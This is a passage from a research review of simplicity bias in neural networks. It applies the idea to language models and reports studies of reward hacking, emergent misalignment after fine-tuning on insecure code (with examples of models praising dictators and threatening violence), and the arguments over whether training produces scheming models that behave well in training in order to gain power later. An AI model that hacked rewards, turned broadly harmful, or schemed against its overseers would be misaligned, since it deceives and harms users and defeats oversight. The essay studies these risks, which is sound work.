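Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used Adam or AdamW throughout and varied the network and the data instead. The networks had to learn a parity rule, in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. According to De Palma and colleagues' results, random wide ReLU networks almost never compute parity over all the input bits, even though that function is simple.

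Trained networks can nevertheless learn such rules from few examples. With 16 input bits there are 65,536 possible inputs, and both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a fully connected network) learned the parity rule perfectly from 8,000 examples. At least 57,536 inputs had no training label, so more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> functions fitted the data. Paren attributes this result to simplicity bias. Training clearly favours the parity rule over most other functions that fit, but the experiment doesn't show whether the map or the optimiser is responsible. A function can be very rare among random networks and still be the most probable of those that fit a particular training set.

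With 18 bits, the transformer's success depended on the number of examples and the number of training steps. The table gives its accuracy on the training examples, then on new ones, where 50% is chance.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps | Steps in proportion to the number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
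| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer fitted nearly all its training data without learning the rule. With 80,000 examples, it failed to fit the data in 10,000 steps but learned the rule perfectly in 100,000 steps. That failure came from too few steps, so it doesn't show how training chooses among functions that fit the data.

Paren also trained both kinds of network on data where some labels were wrong. The transformers were less likely to memorise the errors, while the MLPs were better at learning long parity rules and gained more from extra data. The networks also differed in learning rate, regularisation and number of weights (the transformer had about 35 times as many at the same width setting), so the contrast can't be attributed to the parameter-function map alone.

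In a further test, five short rules were each right 60% of the time and one longer rule was always right. With 8,000 examples, the MLPs and transformers both fitted about 99.9% of the data, but they generally failed to learn the longer rule when it involved ten or more bits. When the short rules had only two bits, the networks generally failed only when the longer rule involved 14. Training can therefore find another fit even when one rule fits and generalises perfectly. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often got worse.

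### When more data favours a more complex rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network should switch from a simple rule to a complex one. They imagine sending someone the labels of *N* training examples in as few bits as possible. The message first describes a rule and then corrects the rule's mistakes, so its average length is

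$$L + N c .$$

Here *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and *c* is the average number of bits needed per label once the rule is known. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits plus 0.6 per label, and a complex one takes 1,000 bits plus 0.3 per label. The simple rule gives the shorter message below 3,000 examples, and the complex rule gives the shorter one above that.

They tested this with coloured handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and shape was more complex but usually more reliable. A second version added small watermarks that predicted the labels very well in the training data, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape and, in the second version, from shape to watermarks. They switched to shape with less data when colour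 was less reliable, and needed more data to switch to watermarks when there were more watermark patterns.

Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. In the watermark version, the networks relied on shape most when the training set was of intermediate size. More data can therefore make a network less robust if the watermarks stop matching the labels in a new setting.

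These switches depend on the data and happen because one rule predicts the labels better than the other. If two rules predict the training labels equally well, *c* is the same for both, and the rule with the shorter description ranks first however many examples there are. Random sampling would give the same ranking if rules with shorter descriptions always had larger volumes. But Marty and colleagues estimated *L* by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up the networks' extra loss on new examples until the networks had learned the rule. This measures how easily a particular training method learns a rule, so changing the optimiser could change *L* without changing any function's volume.

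## Language models: behaviours that training did not reward

The experiments described so far looked at which labels a network gives to a hundred images, or which of two rules it follows. With language models, people usually worry about broader behaviour, such as whether a model trained to write code will also lie to its users. The training data may neither reward nor punish lying, so an honest model and a dishonest one could fit the data equally well. Nobody has measured how often random sampling would produce each. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small new dataset.

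### A behaviour is a set of functions

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next token. Two models that both refuse to help with crimes may word their refusals differently, in which case they share a behaviour but compute different functions. The probability of a behaviour *H* is therefore a sum over all the functions that show it:

$$P_B(H|S) = \sum_{f \in H} P_B(f|S).$$

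This sum can favour a complex behaviour over a simple one. Suppose the training data don't cover 30 yes-or-no questions of opinion. One function that fits the data declines to answer any of them. The others answer yes or no to each, giving 2<sup>30</sup> sets of opinions. Any particular set takes longer to describe than declining, so suppose it is 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) times less probable. Together, the sets are then 32 times more probable than declining.

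| Behaviour | Number of functions | Prior probability of each | Prior probability together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines every question | 1 | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−20</sup> |
| Has an opinion on every question | 2<sup>30</sup> | 2<sup>−45</sup> | 2<sup>−15</sup> |

If no other functions fit, a random draw has opinions 97% of the time, although declining is by far the most probable single function.

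The result depends on which choices training leaves open. If the model could decline each question in either of two wordings, declining would also cover 2<sup>30</sup> functions. If each of those were still 2<sup>25</sup> times as probable as a set of opinions, the model would be far more likely to decline than to give opinions. Choices open to both behaviours, such as wording, cancel out, so we have to look for choices open to only one of them.

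### Bad behaviour that earns reward

Training selects for some bad behaviour. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Because training rewards this behaviour directly, it isn't evidence about which solution training finds when several fit equally well.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) makes a similar distinction between two reasons training might favour simpler algorithms. A simpler algorithm might need fewer weights, so the rest could be used to earn more reward, and training would then still be selecting for reward. Alternatively, training might favour simpler algorithms even when the reward is the same. Only the second possibility concerns the bias of the parameter-function map.

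Training that rewards one kind of misconduct can also produce other kinds that it does not reward. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding by Taylor and colleagues that training models to hack rewards also made them misaligned (harmful and deceptive) in unrelated situations.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 6,000 examples were enough for a model to start praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. They counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security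 course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before (the narrow solution) would seem to fit the code examples about as well as one that behaves badly everywhere (the broad solution). The examples contain nothing about dictators, so they give no obvious reason to prefer the broad solution.

Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't always make a model misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, comparing each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, and ran everything twice with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The effect can be drastic when it occurs. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to finish a sentence about a betrayal of trust. The copy fine-tuned on secure code wrote about ending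 the friendship, while the copy fine-tuned on insecure code described tracking the person down and threatening them with a gun.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model with no safety training and fine-tuned it on only two kinds of safety example, harassment and illegal acts. The model also became safer in categories that the researchers had removed from the data. An explanation of the spread should therefore cover both good and bad behaviour.

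### Larger, or just easier to reach?

Soligo, Turner, Nanda and their colleagues proposed that models learn the broad solution because it is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions, and that the broad one did better on both. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss for a given change in the weights, and more stable if its loss rises less when the weights are disturbed.

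A solution's closeness to the pretrained weights and its breadth both have some connection with volume. Suppose we perturb the pretrained weights at random, drawing the change to each weight from the same bell curve, and measure distances in standard deviations. If the broad solution is 10 units away and the narrow one 12, the probability density is e<sup>22</sup> (about 3.6 billion) times as high at the broad one. If the region around the broad solution is also 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions, its advantage grows by another factor of about 21,000.

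That is not yet a measurement of volume, because it covers only one region for each solution and there may be many others. A few random disturbances also tend to miss the flattest directions, where most of the volume can lie. The more serious problem is that the two solutions may not fit the narrow data equally well. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the same group found that the broad solution consistently reaches a lower loss on that data. If so, ordinary selection explains at least part of the preference.

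Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could avoid the broad solution. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using 29 learning-rate schedules, and looked for a pair of runs in which the one with lower training loss also behaved better on other topics. The differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more answers. We would expect this if the broad solution dominates the region around the starting weights, but the test is weak because every run started from the same weights and used similar steps. The previous section's experiments, which changed the optimiser, produced larger differences.

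In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that checkpoint after 8 of 40 training steps. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, and that stopping early usually avoids it with little loss in task performance.

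The random-sampling posterior doesn't depend on when training stops, so it can't by itself explain why a model behaves one way at step 8 and another at step 40. Falling loss might explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as training loss fell, and the loss can keep falling after a model already does the task well.

Nadaf's measurements on a model with 14 billion weights count against one simple version of the volume explanation. In that version, training favours the broad solution because it lies in an unusually flat direction, along which the loss hardly rises. Nadaf took the weight changes from models that fine-tuning had made misaligned and measured how a loss based on the original model's behaviour rose along them. None of these directions was flat, and their total curvature was about seven times that of a matched set of random directions.

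Steep directions have less low-loss volume around the pretrained weights, but a small change in the weights along them can have a large effect on behaviour. The broad solution could therefore be efficient without occupying a large volume. However, Nadaf measured the curvature around the original model, and a region farther out might have a different shape.

Nadaf also computed the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code. It pointed towards misaligned answers about 6,600 times as strongly as a typical random direction, so a gradient step is very different from a random perturbation. But a step computed from harmless chat pointed the same way slightly more strongly. When the same insecure code had an educational framing, the step pointed that way about 7% less strongly than it did without the framing. After training, the model trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at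 least as often as the one trained on the insecure code, so the contrast Betley and colleagues found didn't reappear in the models' answers. The first step evidently contains some information about intent, but it explains little of the outcome.

### What pretraining contributes

Before fine-tuning, a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. According to a popular explanation, fine-tuning it on bad advice makes it act like the kind of person who gives bad advice, and such a person also behaves badly in other situations.

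Nadaf tested this by having the unmodified model read identical responses twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's internal signals defined a small set of "persona" directions. Directions found in four unrelated domains overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Blocking the shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona signal to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence for one model, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

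Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such signals in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for texts associated with the signals that caused misalignment. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. They used the model's internal signals before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question lies from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern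 of this kind. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the strength of the pattern, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and at the layer where the pattern was clearest.

The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting a training set in another form without changing its content, such as presenting medical advice as computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The direction associated with misalignment in one model didn't always transfer to another. Removing a model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

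The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because a persona can be easier to evoke with some questions than with others, and Nadaf found only partial overlap between domains. Li and colleagues found that the bad behaviour fades with distance from the training data, which makes "the broad solution" a misleading name. Random sampling might produce the same fading. In the Gaussian process used for image classifiers, the outputs for similar inputs are also correlated, so we can't tell from this dependence on distance whether training departs from sampling.

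### Sampling around pretrained weights

Weights drawn from scratch would practically never give a working language model, as the estimate of one in 10<sup>360 million</sup> for the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M suggests. For fine-tuning, it makes more sense to draw small random changes ε to the pretrained weights θ* and keep those that fit the new data:

$$P_{\text{local}}(H|S) = \Pr\left[f_{\theta^*+\varepsilon}\in H \;\middle|\; f_{\theta^*+\varepsilon}\ \text{fits}\ S\right].$$

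Fine-tuning resembles RNA evolution more than training from scratch does. Fine-tuning starts from one pretrained model and RNA evolution from one inherited sequence, so what each finds first depends on what lies near its starting point.

Local sampling also changes the meaning of "simple". The simplicity-bias bound depends on an outcome's complexity given the map, and being given the map makes little difference when the map has a short description. After pretraining, the map includes billions of learned weights that have no short description, much like the random matrix whose favoured outputs were no simpler than the rest. The bound then rules out a high probability only for behaviours that take long to describe given the pretrained model.

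"Act like a villain" may be a very short description for a model trained on thousands of stories about villains, whereas "give bad medical advice but be honest about everything else" needs an extra condition. This explanation is a conjecture, though it would fit the persona experiments rather well. Even if it is right, a short description only raises the upper limit on a behaviour's probability, and the probability itself may still be low.

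Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, have shown that local sampling is practical. They added random noise to every weight of pretrained models and measured how often this improved performance on a task. For a score *s* and a margin *m*, they define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta^*+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta^*)+m\right],$$

with σ = 0.001 in their main measurements. In models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. The improved models were mostly specialists, and changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

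Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. In a typical run, they drew 5,000 random changes to the model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and had the 50 resulting models vote on each answer. For models of up to 8 billion weights, the vote mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. The comparison favoured the vote, because it combined 50 answers while the reinforcement learning results used one. The best single model did substantially worse than the vote. On a set of school maths problems, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came only from putting answers in the required format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong.

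The method failed completely without pretraining and didn't help a small GPT-2 model. A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why. They trained a small network to continue curves and then perturbed its weights. When the training data included many types of curve, the perturbed copies continued a line in many different ways, whereas after training on straight lines alone they behaved nearly alike. The behaviours near the pretrained weights therefore depend on what the network learned before, and we can't discover them by studying an untrained network of the same design.

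None of these experiments measured misconduct. A direct test would perturb a pretrained model at random, keep the versions that write insecure code, and count how many also behave badly outside coding. Few random changes would fit thousands of insecure examples as closely as fine-tuning does, so the test might have to allow a weaker fit. Most of the emergent misalignment experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them, so the random changes should have the same restricted form.

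### The counting argument for scheming

Scheming is an extreme case of a behaviour that reward can't tell apart from the intended one. Carlsmith's abstract defines it as performing well in training in order to gain power later, and puts the probability at about 25% if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs that are capable of it. Much of the debate concerns a counting argument, which runs roughly as follows:

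1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It must want what the training rewards, or something that nearly always goes with it, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning reward now helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than non-schemers with high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

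The second premise assumes that scheming would work, for instance that behaving well in training protects the model's goal from further change. Carlsmith explains the argument but doesn't fully accept the fourth step, which treats training as a uniform random choice from a list of models. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would overcome that ratio, and a large training run has far more. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

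Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* and construct a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are vastly more functions of the second kind, so by this argument training should produce a network that fails on new data.

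Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. About 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> functions assign a possible total to every pair of numbers, and almost all of those that fit the 992 sums do badly on the rest. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network should fail on new sums, but it generalised. Belrose and Pope blame this mistaken prediction on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we know of no reason to favour any. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

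### Goals, functions or weight settings

The overfitting example shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict training, and the sampling experiments support this. In the main digit experiment, counting functions would predict far too many errors, whereas counting weight settings gave an error close to that of trained networks.

But this comparison also limits the criticism, because one kind of counting did work. Simple functions have more weight settings, so counting weight settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. Evan Hubinger and other commenters on the essay called for a corrected argument along these lines. One commenter still expects most of the remaining weight to belong to goals nobody intended. That may be so, but nobody has done the count, and we can't infer its outcome from the result for digits.

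Under Guess and Check, bad classifiers disappear as the training set grows, but more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the share of perfect schemers, because they make no mistakes in training. The guarantees for random sampling cover new inputs that resemble the training inputs, whereas a schemer would misbehave only when its situation changes.

Another commenter mentions a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows an ordinary failure. Their agent had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, whereas a schemer would have collected the coin wherever it was. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels fixed the failure.

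Belrose and Pope also doubt that there are goals to count. In their view, a goal is a way of summarising how a system behaves, not a separate part that training fills in. If they are right, a list of possible goals is no better a basis for counting than a list of possible functions. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to make a related point. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. The post recommends studying the process that selects AI systems before assigning probabilities to goals. One reader objects that human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of assigning those probabilities. The author replies that random strings of DNA would also rarely produce organisms with legs, yet evolution produces them readily.

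### Would simplicity favour a schemer?

If training favours simple functions, it matters whether schemers are simpler than the alternatives. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith considers the argument that they are simpler because training could give a schemer whichever long-term goal is easiest to represent, while other models need particular and perhaps complicated goals.

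Carlsmith judges the advantage to be very small, because any capable model already needs concepts of honesty and reward to do its job. The only extra information it needs is what makes one of its concepts serve as a goal. If it has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

This is persuasive if simplicity matters because it frees up weights for other uses. But 50 bits is large when measured by volume. If any of the 2<sup>50</sup> concepts would do as a schemer's goal, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> times as many schemers as there would be with a single fixed goal, just as the free choice of opinions multiplied the number in the example with 30 questions.

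Schemers' need for extra reasoning would count against this advantage, since a schemer must decide to play along with training and work out when to stop. Carlsmith regards this need as the main argument against schemers. Schemers as a group are about 1,000 times less probable than honest models if that reasoning fixes 60 more bits of the weights than an honest model needs, but about 1,000 times more probable if it fixes 40 more. Nobody has measured the advantage or the number of extra bits, and an error of 20 bits is easy to make when the volumes of functions differ by thousands of orders of magnitude.

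Belrose and Pope add that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, and that a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. The first claim agrees with the results for untrained networks, but those results concern typical inputs and random changes. A few well-chosen changes to an input can still reverse an untrained network's answer, so a rare and specific trigger does not clearly conflict with the bias. Language models have also had a great deal of training, so results for untrained networks may not apply to them.

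Carlsmith also has doubts about the simplicity-bias bound. If a probable function counts as simple merely because its high probability allows a short code for it, the bound seems to apply to every distribution and reveal little about any of them. The objection is fair for an arbitrary map, but not for an untrained network's map, which itself has a short description. Carlsmith finds the experiments with compression-based complexity more substantial, but they also used untrained networks and can't show how complex a schemer would be relative to a pretrained model.

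Carlsmith expects a model's goals to have some connection with its training. He finds it hard to believe that a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen because that was the simplest long-term goal, as might happen if training selected strongly for simplicity and ignored everything else.

That connection would come from the path training takes, which counting leaves out. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith says his report contains two arguments about that path. One is that training may turn an early, imperfect goal into the nearest goal that earns full reward. *Summing up “Scheming AIs”* concedes that this argument also involves counting, because it assumes that goals that lead to scheming are common and therefore likely to be nearby. RNA folding is a reason to be cautious about that inference, because even some very common shapes were hard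 to reach from where the population started.
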